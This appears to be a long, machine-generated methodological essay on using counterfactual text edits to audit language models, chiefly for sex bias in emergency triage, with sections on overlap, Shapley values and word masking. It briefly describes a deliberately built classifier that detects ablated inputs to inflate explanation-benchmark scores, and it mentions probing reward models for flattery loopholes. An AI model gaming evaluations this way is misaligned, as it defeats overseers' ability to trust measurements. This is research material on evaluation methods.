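# When counterfactual text edits fall outside a language model's training distribution: overlap and bias in effect estimates

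## Measuring a language model by editing its input

A counterfactual edit is meant to change one feature of a text, the target attribute, and leave the rest as it was. Researchers use such edits to find out which features affect a language model's output. They run the model on the original and edited texts and attribute any difference in output to the target attribute. The method takes little compute, needs no access to the model's inner workings, and works on any system that accepts text. However, a language model produces an output for any string, including strings that hardly anyone would write, and its output for a very strange text may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary ones.

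### One vignette, two versions

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, often using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) audits how five language models assign these levels. Each vignette, or short case description, follows a template. It gives the patient's name, age and gender on the first line, followed by the complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and ends with a request for a level and the reasons for it. The clinical details come from the de-identified records of a Boston hospital, but the first names are invented.

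Suppose a vignette describes a 59-year-old male with chest pain, and the model outputs 2. We then change only "male" to "female" and run the model again. If the output is now 3, the model has rated the same complaint, pulse and blood pressure as less urgent in a woman.

The simplest summary of thousands of such pairs is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes (between 9.9% and 43.8% for the models in *EQUITRIAGE*). The flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes, so Young and Matthews also divide the number of flips in which the model rates the female version as less urgent by the number in which it rates the male version as less urgent. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of flip are equally common.

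Most prose has no separate field for gender, so researchers usually have another model rewrite free text. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with an instruction to swap the gender "making no other changes". In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and supplied worked examples to keep the rewrites clinically plausible. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds text without replacing any. It records a model's answer to the plain vignette, inserts a single phrase about, for example, the patient's housing or insurance, and measures the shift from that vignette's baseline.

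Any of these can introduce off-target changes, meaning anything else the edit alters, such as length, grammar, style or coherence. Random variation is easier to deal with. The triage audit with inserted phrases turns off random sampling of the output, and *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) repeats every run ten times. Young and Matthews ran the same 500 vignettes through one model twice to measure how often the answer changes when the text is identical.

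Bias audits of this kind have a precedent in labour economics. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names to résumés and counted the replies from employers. According to Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), employers called back 6.45% of the résumés with Black-sounding names and 9.65% of those with White-sounding names.

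The same procedure has at least three other uses with language models:

- **Explaining a classifier.** If a program labels a film review as positive, deleting or replacing a word can show whether the label hangs on it.
- **Testing a reward model.** A reward model scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. Making a response longer or more flattering, but no more correct, helps to show what earns a high score.
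- **Testing written reasoning.** Many models write out steps before they answer. Researchers cut those steps short, plant a mistake in them or reword them, and check whether the final answer moves. Others slip a hint into the question and look for any mention of it in the reasoning.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) treat bias audits and tests of written reasoning as one method, with the shared assumption that a change in the output comes from the factor the researcher meant to change.

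### Potential outcomes and averages

Statistics has a standard vocabulary for such comparisons. Let Z stand for the target attribute (1 for female, 0 for male), X for the rest of the text, and Y for the output, say 1 if the model calls the case urgent and 0 if not. Vignette i then has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the output for its female version, and Yᵢ(0), the output for its male version. The effect for that vignette is the difference:

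τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

With people, we can observe only one of the two outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026), in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*, describe this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Trying both in turn does not solve it. In Ding's example, a headache persists without aspirin and goes away after a later dose. The person before the dose and the person after it count as two different experimental units, because the headache might have gone away anyway.

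A language model seems to avoid this problem because its weights (the numbers that training sets) are the same on both runs. If each run starts fresh and uses no random sampling, the first does not affect the second. The researcher can therefore observe both Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) for the same vignette, which is not possible for a patient in a clinical trial.

The escape is only partial because Yᵢ(1) has to refer to one definite outcome. The framework assumes that a treatment has no hidden versions, but a vignette can indicate "female" with a single word, pronouns or a first name, and each might produce a different answer. Schwitter and colleagues point out that a researcher can manipulate such a feature only by changing the wording, which may also change other features.

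Single vignettes are rarely of interest, so researchers average. The average treatment effect covers a whole population of texts:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E means the average over that population. The effect on the treated covers only the texts that had the attribute to begin with:

τ_T = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]

The average treatment effect and the effect on the treated can differ a good deal. Suppose an archive holds 100 records from men and 100 from women. Seventy of the men and thirty of the women have chest pain, and everyone else has abdominal pain. Suppose also that the word "female" reduces the chance that a model calls a case urgent by 10 percentage points in chest-pain cases and has no effect in abdominal cases. Half of all the records are chest-pain cases, so the average treatment effect is −5 points. Only 30% of the women's records are, so the effect on the treated is −3 points.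 Both figures are correct, but they correspond to different estimands, where an estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate, including the set of texts that go into the average.

The archive also shows why anyone bothers with editing. Suppose now that the patient's sex has no effect on the model at all: it calls 80% of chest-pain cases urgent and 40% of abdominal cases, whoever the patient is. A researcher who skipped the edits and simply compared the women's records with the men's would find 52% urgent against 68%, a gap of 16 points with no sex effect behind it. This is confounding: the rest of the text differs between the groups and also affects the output. In symbols,

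E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = τ_T + { E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] }

The term in braces is the bias, which here accounts for the entire −16 points. A clean edit removes this bias because both versions of a vignette share the same X.

### Overlap, and two ways for it to fail

The propensity score is the probability that a text has the target attribute, given the rest of the text:

e(X) = Pr(Z = 1 | X)

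In the archive it is 0.3 for chest pain and 0.7 for abdominal pain. Overlap, which many authors call positivity, is the condition that each value of the attribute can occur with every version of the rest:

0 < e(X) < 1

Many statistical results need strict overlap, which requires the propensity score e(X) to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Adding ten men with prostate trouble to the archive would violate overlap, because e(X) is 0 for their records.

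In ordinary data analysis, an overlap failure like this is hard to miss. One common estimator divides by the propensity score, so it is undefined when that score is zero. Ding also notes that if a unit could never have received the other treatment, its outcome under that treatment may have no clear meaning. King and Zeng call such an outcome an "extreme counterfactual". With edited text, nothing signals the failure. When the researcher types "female" into the prostate record, the model still returns a level from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages it with the rest.

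Overlap can fail because a combination cannot occur, or because it can occur but is rare in the data. The first is a structural failure and the second a practical one, to use the names in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025). Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call them deterministic and stochastic, and write the conditions as two inequalities, one about a population and one about a sample:

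Pr(Z = z | X = x) ≥ ε > 0 for every x in the population

P̂r(Z = z | X = x) > 0 for every x in the sample

The hat marks a proportion observed in the data. If the first inequality fails, the second fails too, but the second can also fail by chance when the first holds. Their example of a structural failure is estimating the effect of pregnancy on heart disease across everyone in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that even infinite data cannot fix a structural failure. A practical failure may shrink as the sample grows.

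Researchers often cannot tell from the data alone which kind of failure it is, and need outside knowledge of the subject to decide. In a small table from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group were treated. It may be that nobody in that group could have gone untreated. Or each person may have had a 1% chance of going untreated, in which case all 15 would still be treated about 86% of the time.

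Practical violations of overlap are nearly universal in text. If X is all the other words in the document, almost every value of X occurs only once, so it appears with only one value of Z. The sample inequality then fails in almost every row. The researcher must therefore assume that documents resemble one another in a few features that matter, such as the complaint or the patient's age, and compare them on those features.

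Designers of clinical audits screen for structural failures. Young and Matthews first drop obstetric visits, then leave 22 of the remaining 9,368 vignettes unpaired because the complaint is sex-linked, such as one involving pregnancy or the prostate. Gourabathina and colleagues remove cases that contain gender-specific terms. Their benchmark has tone rewrites for all 100 of its cancer cases but gender swaps for only 59, presumably because of this filter. If so, the gender result describes a narrower set of cancer patients than the tone result. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* avoids the problem by using vignettes that clinicians wrote so that the patient's sex carries no diagnostic information.

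Practical failures get through these screens more easily. A rule about complaints will not catch an estrogen patch in the medication list, which stays fixed when the gender changes. A narrower edit can also make the text less plausible. The main comparison in *EQUITRIAGE* changes the first name together with the gender, which keeps the text believable but does not isolate the effect of the gender word. To isolate it, Young and Matthews also ran a version that keeps the name. In their example, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male", a patient whom few records would contain.

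### The texts a model learned from

A combination can be impossible in one collection of texts and merely rare in another. Pregnant men are missing from most hospital records but appear in news stories about transgender men, in fiction and in jokes. For a language model, the relevant collection is its training distribution, the mix of texts it was trained on, and training uses these texts in stages.

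In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, and also have it write its own responses and adjust its weights to favor those that score well. A misspelled forum post about a rash is ordinary pretraining text but may be rare in the later stages, while the reverse may be true of a formal request to assign a triage level. A text can therefore be common in one stage's data but rare in the stage that most influenced how the model answers.

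Training support is the range of texts for which the training data gave the model something to learn from. Out-of-distribution text is text that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. Unseen text can still be in distribution. Nearly every new vignette is unseen, but one about a 59-year-old woman with chest pain and a pulse of 88 is close to many descriptions the model learned from. The model still gives an answer when a text is far from anything it learned from, but the training data did little to determine that answer, so two models that agree on ordinary cases could disagree.

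Overlap and support are related but separate conditions. If p is the probability of a text under the training distribution, the propensity score for a vignette with two versions is

e(X) = p(female version) / [p(female version) + p(male version)]

For the prostate record, the score is close to 0 because one version is fairly common and the other almost never occurs. But the score can be 0.5 when both versions are extremely rare, as with a garbled template that nobody would write about either sex. Overlap then formally holds even though both texts lie outside the model's training support.

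Outsiders can seldom compute any of this, because developers usually keep the training data private for commercial and legal reasons. Some models, such as Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano in the triage audit, are available only through a service that receives and returns text. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but not their training texts. A few research groups publish a full pretraining corpus, but trillions of tokens are hard to search for anything looser than an exact phrase. The later stages of training are even harder to examine, because the model learned partly from its own output, which the developer may never have kept. Outsiders cannot always substitute the model's own estimate of how likely a text is, because, as Yang and colleagues note, closed models such as Anthropic's Claude do not release the necessary token probabilities.

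## What counts as bias when the model will answer any text

### Three conditions that can fail separately

Researchers often confuse three conditions that an edited text should meet. Overlap depends on the corpus, training support depends on the model's training data, and feasibility requires the editing procedure to be able to produce a coherent version of the text.

Suppose a women's clinic holds thousands of notes about bladder infections. Every patient is female, so overlap fails throughout the archive. However, notes about men with bladder infections are common in other medical writing, and changing the patient's sex takes a few words. Making this edit would violate overlap but probably not bias an audit's effect estimate.

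Suppose a Spanish hospital has equal numbers of notes about men and women with the same complaints. A script replaces "hombre" with "mujer" but leaves the adjectives in the masculine, so the sentences are ungrammatical. Overlap holds, and well-formed notes about women lie within the training support, but the script doesn't produce them. A better editor can have the opposite problem. If asked to turn a man's prostate record into a woman's, a capable language model can write a grammatical, consistent note about her enlarged prostate, but very few texts resemble such a note.

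In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. An earlier editing method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to a breast cancer dataset. To avoid such infeasible cases, they paired each record with another real record that differed in at most two features. This guarantees that the second patient occurs in the dataset, but not that the text describing the patient has training support, because a template turns each row into prose, and few clinicians would describe a patient as "between 40 and 50 years old". A bias audit also has to identify which feature changed the answer, which is impossible from a pair in which two features differ.

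### The objection that nothing is missing

Statisticians need overlap because they observe only one potential outcome for each patient. They estimate the other from similar patients who received the other treatment, and overlap guarantees that such patients exist.

A researcher can run a language model on both versions of a text and doesn't need to borrow the missing outcome from similar texts, so it is hard to see why overlap would matter. The model's output for a prostate record edited to say "female" is as much a fact about the model as its output for the original record. On this view, a contradictory vignette may be silly, but it can't cause bias.

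The objection is right about one quantity. Bias is a gap between an estimate and its estimand, so the same number can be exact for one estimand and badly wrong for another. Let f(x) be the model's output for a text x, and let x′ be the edited version. The effect of the edit as made, averaged over the texts that the researcher edited, is

τ_edit = average of [f(x′) − f(x)]

This needs no assumption about how plausible x′ is. If the output doesn't vary between runs, the researcher simply observes it. The effect over supported texts is

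τ_S = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X in S]

where S is the set of remaining texts for which both versions could plausibly occur. Running the model can't reveal which texts belong to S. Nor can it show that the edit changed only the target attribute, which τ_S also requires.

The résumé experiment has a similar gap. Random assignment makes the difference in callbacks a sound estimate of the effect of the name. But, as Ding notes, critics may object that the effect of perceived race differs from the effect of actual race. Sending out more résumés would not resolve this objection, because it concerns which effect the experiment estimates.

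### A hundred vignettes

An invented example shows how far apart the two estimands can be. A researcher has 100 vignettes about men and a model that rates urgency from 0 to 100. Eighty of the vignettes describe complaints that either sex can have, and changing "male" to "female" raises the rating of each by 2 points. The other twenty concern prostate trouble. The same change makes them contradictory, and their ratings jump by 30 points. The average change is

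(80 × 2 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 760 / 100 = 7.6

The effect of the edit as made is 7.6 points, and the effect over supported texts is 2. Both figures are calculated correctly, but anyone who reads 7.6 as the extra urgency that the model assigns to women overstates it almost fourfold. No vignette moved by close to 7.6 points, and the contradictory fifth of the sample accounts for 600 of the 760 total points.

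A bigger sample doesn't fix this, because ten thousand vignettes in the same mix would still average 7.6, and the narrower confidence interval would make the wrong reading look better supported. Contradictory texts can also hide an effect. If those twenty ratings had each fallen by 8 points, the average would have been exactly zero. Dropping the twenty contradictory texts recovers the effect of 2 points, provided that the researcher can identify them.

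### What the measured change is made of

It is tempting to split those 30 points into a real effect of 2 and a reaction to nonsense of 28. The general form of the idea is

measured change = target effect + off-target changes + reaction to unfamiliar text

To give the three terms a definite meaning, we need two texts that the researcher usually doesn't have. Suppose a rewriting model turns a man's chest-pain vignette into a woman's, adds that she looks anxious, and leaves several stray "he"s in the history. Let x be the original and x₃ this flawed rewrite. Let x₁ be a clean female version, and x₂ the clean version plus the sentence about anxiety. Then

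f(x₃) − f(x) = [f(x₁) − f(x)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + [f(x₃) − f(x₂)]

The brackets hold the target effect, the effect of the added sentence, and the effect of pronouns that switch halfway through the note. Stray pronouns are also an off-target change, but they have a separate bracket because they make the text strange, unlike changes that ordinary notes also contain. The sum is always exact because the intermediate outputs cancel.

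The split fails if one of the intermediate texts doesn't exist. The prostate record has no ordinary female version, so there is no x₁ and the target effect is undefined. Subtracting 2 from 30 assumes that sex would matter as much in prostate cases as it does in chest pain, and nothing in the data supports that. In other cases there is no x₂, because the added content itself makes the text strange.

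Interactions cause a different problem, because the effect credited to each edit depends on which edit comes first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original vignette scores 50. Changing only the sex gives 52, adding only the anxious sentence gives 55, and doing both gives 63. If we change the sex first, it accounts for 2 points and the sentence for 11. If we add the sentence first, it accounts for 5 points and the sex for 8. Both orders add up to 13, and nothing in the model's outputs favors one over the other. The researcher has to decide whether the target is the effect of sex in calm patients or in anxious ones.

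One could also average over the two orders, which gives 5 points to sex and 8 to the sentence. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players by what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. It became one of the most popular ways to explain predictions from tables of data, and its users have argued for years about whether the calculation should include impossible inputs.

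### True to the model or true to the data

Take a program that predicts income from age, sex, education and so on. To compute a Shapley value, a researcher needs the program's output when only some of these features are known. But the program needs a full set of inputs, so something has to fill the gaps. If K is the set of known features and v(K) the output to be attributed to them, the two main choices are

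interventional: v(K) = E[f(x_K, X_rest)]

observational: v(K) = E[f(X) | X_K = x_K]

The interventional version fills in missing features with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, so it can produce impossible cases such as a pregnant man. The observational version uses only values from cases that match the known features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a person's real features from the inputs given to an algorithm. The inputs cause the output, however the real features are causally related, and anyone can set an input by hand. Their simplest example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. The observational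 method assigns 0.25 to each feature, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The interventional method assigns the full 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, which describes the function better.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against filling in values so freely in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. (The data manifold is, roughly, the region of possible inputs where real data lie.) They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained a copy further with a penalty for depending on sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Even so, its interventional Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the observational values for the two networks stayed similar. A network can reconstruct sex from other features, so it can keep a bias after it stops using the column labeled "sex". In a triage audit,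 a model could likewise infer sex from the medication list and ignore the word "female". Changing that word would then have no effect, even though the model may treat real women differently.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues created data for which they knew the right explanation. Each point had twenty features that normally agreed, apart from noise, but in a few outliers the first five took the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a point is an outlier should rank those five highest. The interventional method failed to do this in a quarter of cases when noise was lowest and in two-thirds when it was highest. The method combines values from different points, and this created new outliers.

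*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises a related objection to permutation, which shuffles one feature across records and measures how much accuracy falls. If a dataset records both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the paper's main simulation, ten features feed a known linear formula, and two of them are strongly correlated. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks both ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same weight, while linear models kept the right order.

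A simpler simulation in the same paper shows the cause. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ closely follows x₁, so the data include almost no cases where one is high and the other is low. The forests' predictions for those cases depended on x₂. Neural networks trained on data like this also differed from one another much more on those cases than on cases near the data. Copies of a text classifier trained from different random seeds may likewise differ more on unusual inputs.

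In the forest example, a score that rates x₂ as important describes the forest correctly, because the forest does use x₂ in the corners. The score misdescribes the process that generated the data, however, and is a poor guide to how the forest treats the inputs it normally receives. Hooker and Mentch are right to call such scores misleading for most purposes, but someone who expects inputs from the corners would want to see them.

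Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application, and they give an example for each. In the first, a bank's model has rejected a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top-ranked ones to the dataset average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. The second is a search for genes that affect a drug response. The researchers simulated a response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements from leukemia patients, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. Here the predictive model is only a means of learning about biology, so it helps to spread credit across genes that vary together.

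The loan result supports interventional methods less strongly than it seems to. Chen and colleagues scored the explanations by the model's own predicted risk, which favors whichever method follows the model most closely. Their loan model was also a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds. Unlike a large language model, which is far from linear, it extrapolates predictably, so the test leaves out the erratic behavior that worries Frye and colleagues.

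The argument continues. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation errors and propose three alternatives. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats the choice between the two Shapley methods as controversial and computes both.

Counterfactual edits are interventional, and τ_edit is "true to the model". The effect over supported texts fits neither the interventional nor the observational approach. It holds the rest of the text fixed, so it doesn't attribute an effect to a feature merely because that feature is correlated with another, and it leaves out impossible combinations. However, it is sometimes undefined. When x₁ and x₂ always agree, as in the example from Janzing and colleagues, no case supports both values of x₂.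 The interventional and observational Shapley values coincide if all the features are independent, but the words of a text never are.

### Extreme counterfactuals

Political scientists have met the same difficulty in regression. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, consider a model of US presidential approval. The model can estimate how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and the same formula gives an answer for 200 points. The confidence interval widens, but it still depends on the formula holding that far out, where there are no data to test it. In a plainer companion paper, *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), they fit a straight line and a curve to the same simulated data. The two are almost indistinguishable within the range of the data but separate dramatically beyond it. They conclude that "some questions cannot be answered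 reliably from some data sets".

The 2006 paper also contains a short proof. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give about the same prediction at a central point X* of the data, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Moving from X* to some other point x can change the first prediction by at most L₁ times the distance, and the second by at most L₂ times the distance. So, approximately,

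|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

This is only an upper limit. Two models may agree far from the data, but the room for disagreement grows with distance.

To measure how often counterfactuals fall outside the data, King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly records of countries and switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the switched records fell inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every real record. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 fell inside the hull, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 did not. About 18% of the switches from autocracy stayed inside, compared with 53% of the switches from democracy. Similarly, an audit that changes men to women may have much better or worse support than one that changes women to men, even with the same complaints.

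Critics proposed other distance measures that rely on assumptions about how the data arose. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their own tests may be too conservative if those assumptions hold, but think researchers are rarely sure enough of the assumptions.

The analogy with language models is limited because a political scientist uses a regression to learn about countries, while an auditor studies the language model itself. A wild prediction from the regression is an error, but a wild output from the language model is a true observation of it. King and Zeng's warning therefore does not apply to the effect of the edit as made, only to extending the result to ordinary patients or to another model. For example, two versions of a triage model might agree on all eighty ordinary vignettes and differ by 40 points on the twenty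 contradictory ones, so a hospital that measured 7.6 this year has little reason to expect the same figure after an upgrade.

King and Zeng also suggest avoiding some extreme counterfactuals by changing several variables at once. For example, a rise in both democracy and national income is closer to what happens in the world than a rise in democracy with income held fixed. The triage audit that changed the first name along with the gender used the same approach.

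### Choosing the estimand

The right estimand depends on who will use the result and for what.

| Use | Estimand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of ordinary triage | Effect over supported texts | The result should describe patients who actually arrive |
| Stress test with corrupted records | Effect of the edit as made | The contradictory records are what the test is about |
| Search for loopholes in a reward model | Effect of the edit as made | Training can push another model toward any odd text that scores well |
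| Advice to a rejected loan applicant | Effect of the edit as made, for changes the applicant could really make | The bank will run this exact model on the new application |
| Forecast for the next model version | Effect over supported texts | Reactions to strange text may not survive retraining |

Which texts are plausible depends on where the model will run. Suppose a hospital's software sometimes merges two patients' files, so that 5% of the vignettes reaching the model are contradictory. Those vignettes are part of ordinary use there, even if the model learned little about such texts in training. With the invented numbers from before, the average effect over all the vignettes the model receives at this hospital would be 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 points. An auditor who reported 7.6 would overstate the problem, and one who reported 2 would understate it.

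A strict notion of support would also exclude patients with rare combinations of traits. Pregnant transgender men, for example, are rare in hospital records, but a triage error could be especially dangerous for them. Swapping one word in a pregnant woman's record is a poor way to study them, because the result looks more like a clerical error than a note about a real person. A clinician would normally write that the patient is a transgender man. An audit that uses notes written this way can examine how the model treats these patients without relying on its reaction to an apparent mistake.

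## Deleting and masking words

The simplest counterfactual edit removes a word to see how much the output depended on it. The target attribute is then the presence of that word, and its importance is

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

where f(x) is the model's confidence in the label it chose for the full text. Programs that highlight the "important" words in a text often score them this way, and researchers then check the highlights by removing many words at once.

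### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two scores are standard for this check. If R is the set of highlighted words, then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the words in R)

Good highlights have a low sufficiency score, because the model stays confident when it sees only the highlighted words, and a high comprehensiveness score, because it loses confidence without them. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) give the example of a classifier that is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is a positive review. Shown only "gorgeous seductive", it is 72% confident, so the sufficiency score is 0.06. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both scores to current language models.

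Hardly any reviewer would write only "gorgeous seductive". Deletion can also change what a text means. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of a prompt containing "Age: 50", where removing the "5" can leave a person aged 0. It deletes the whole field instead, which at least avoids stating a false age.

### The argument from a single mask token

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised an early concern about removing parts of an image to test a classifier. Accuracy may fall because information is gone or because the removal introduced artifacts that the model never saw in training.

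Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. For one trained model, removing the words is clearly what changed the output, which implies that the effect of the edit as made is never in question. A model trained on such texts might have given a different output, but it would be a different model.

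People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Hase and colleagues object that, on inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on its random initialization and its designers' choices. They call an explanation based on such outputs "socially misaligned", meaning that it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example uses BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in words hidden behind a special mask token. Suppose someone trains BERT further to label single words as positive or negative, then explains each label by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation now compares f(word) with the same number, f(mask). The sentiment data never included a bare mask, so nothing in them determined that number. If one copy of the model gives "wonderful" a score of 0.95 and the mask 0.5, the word's importance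 is 0.45. A second copy, trained from another random seed, could label every word identically but give the mask 0.9, and the importance would drop to 0.05. (These figures are invented.)

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately exploited this freedom. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was intact, reduced to its highlighted words, or missing those words. Intact texts went to the original classifier. For the other two kinds, the system returned whatever confidence would improve the scores. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one set of highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's performance on intact reviews did not change. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with this trick, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, but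 the result proves that a model's behavior on ordinary texts does not determine its comprehensiveness score.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues then tested how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with ten random seeds each on two datasets. SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy, which they treated as a proxy for how unfamiliar the texts were to the models.

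| Method | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The text with the model's attention to the removed words switched off | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A mask token in place of each word | One of the two best |
| Slicing out | A shorter text with the gaps closed | Up to 4.72 points behind the attention mask |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that encode the word | Up to 10.45 points behind the mask token |
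| Averaging | Several texts with plausible words filled in | Often more than 10 points behind the best |

Their remedy was to train on ablated inputs, meaning texts with words removed. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with at least half of its words removed at random and kept the original label. This improved accuracy on ablated texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the four methods they tried it with. They left out averaging because it required too much computation. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

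Training on ablated texts also changed the explanation scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the highlights with the highest comprehensiveness. The best score was 55.78 for ordinary models and 31.62 for models trained on ablated texts. They conclude that high scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

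Part of the drop may instead be a true difference between the two models. A model trained with the original label, however many words are missing, learns to answer from whatever remains, so it may depend less on any particular words. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Unfamiliar text or lost information

A drop in accuracy alone does not show that a text is unfamiliar to the model. If "not" is deleted from "not good", even a perfect reader would get the review wrong. Hase and colleagues partly avoid this problem by removing the same share of random words under each method. Each method then loses about the same amount of information, so any remaining difference in accuracy should come from the method.

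That reasoning works fairly well for the first four rows of the table but not for averaging, which adds new information. If the adjective in "a wonderful film" is hidden and the replacement model fills in "terrible", the classifier correctly labels the new sentence negative, but this counts as an error because the original label was positive. When 80% of the words are missing, the replacement model has to generate most of the text. The comparison was also uneven. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random sets of removed words for each text, but they used only one set for averaging because it was so slow. Averaging's poor result therefore doesn't show that it produces stranger texts.

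Masking every word gives a cleaner test, because a model that treats masks as missing information should then do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuned models can fall below that baseline. The shortfall must come from how the models respond to the masks, since lost information cannot explain it. BERT-style pretraining masks only about 12% to 15% of words, far fewer than these tests do. Madsen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models with half of each batch masked at rates from 0% to 100%, and added a statistical test of whether the masked inputs were in-distribution for the model.

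### Retraining after removal

The 2018 benchmark uses a different fix, known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher deletes the highest-ranked words from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Because the new model is trained only on shortened texts, such texts are no longer outside its training distribution.

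In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) removed 10% of the words in film reviews and retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when they chose the words by the leave-one-out formula at the start of this section, but only to 89.2% when they chose at random. The formula therefore finds informative words, even though it relies on unnatural texts.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the highlights may be wrong or other words may carry the same information. A review that says both "great" and "superb" is still clearly positive after either word is deleted. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this by ranking the remaining words again after each round of removal, so that a good method identifies "superb" once "great" is removed.

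A retrained model can also learn the label from the positions of the masks, for example if the highlighted words tend to come early in positive reviews and late in negative ones. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes earlier findings of this kind of leakage in image classifiers. Moreover, the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. ROAR measures how much information the words carry about the label, so it is closer to "true to the data" than "true to the model". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates ROAR among the more defensible tests, but notes that the computation needed for retraining has limited it to small experiments.

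### Plausible replacement words

Averaging over replacements leaves the model alone and tries to repair the text. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide one word, ask BERT which words could fill the gap, and weight the classifier's output for each by its probability:

average output = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w)

The importance of the original word is the difference between f(x) and this average. Kim and colleagues compare the two on a log-odds scale, but the main weakness is easier to see with plain probabilities. The original word is itself one of the candidates and contributes no difference, so

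importance = Σ p(w | rest) × [f(x) − f(text with w)], summed over the other words

In Pham and colleagues' example, "hot air balloons", BERT assigns "hot" a probability of 0.9997. All other words together have a probability of 0.0003, and no difference in brackets can exceed 1, so the importance of "hot" cannot exceed 0.0003. Its importance stayed near zero even when they replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones.

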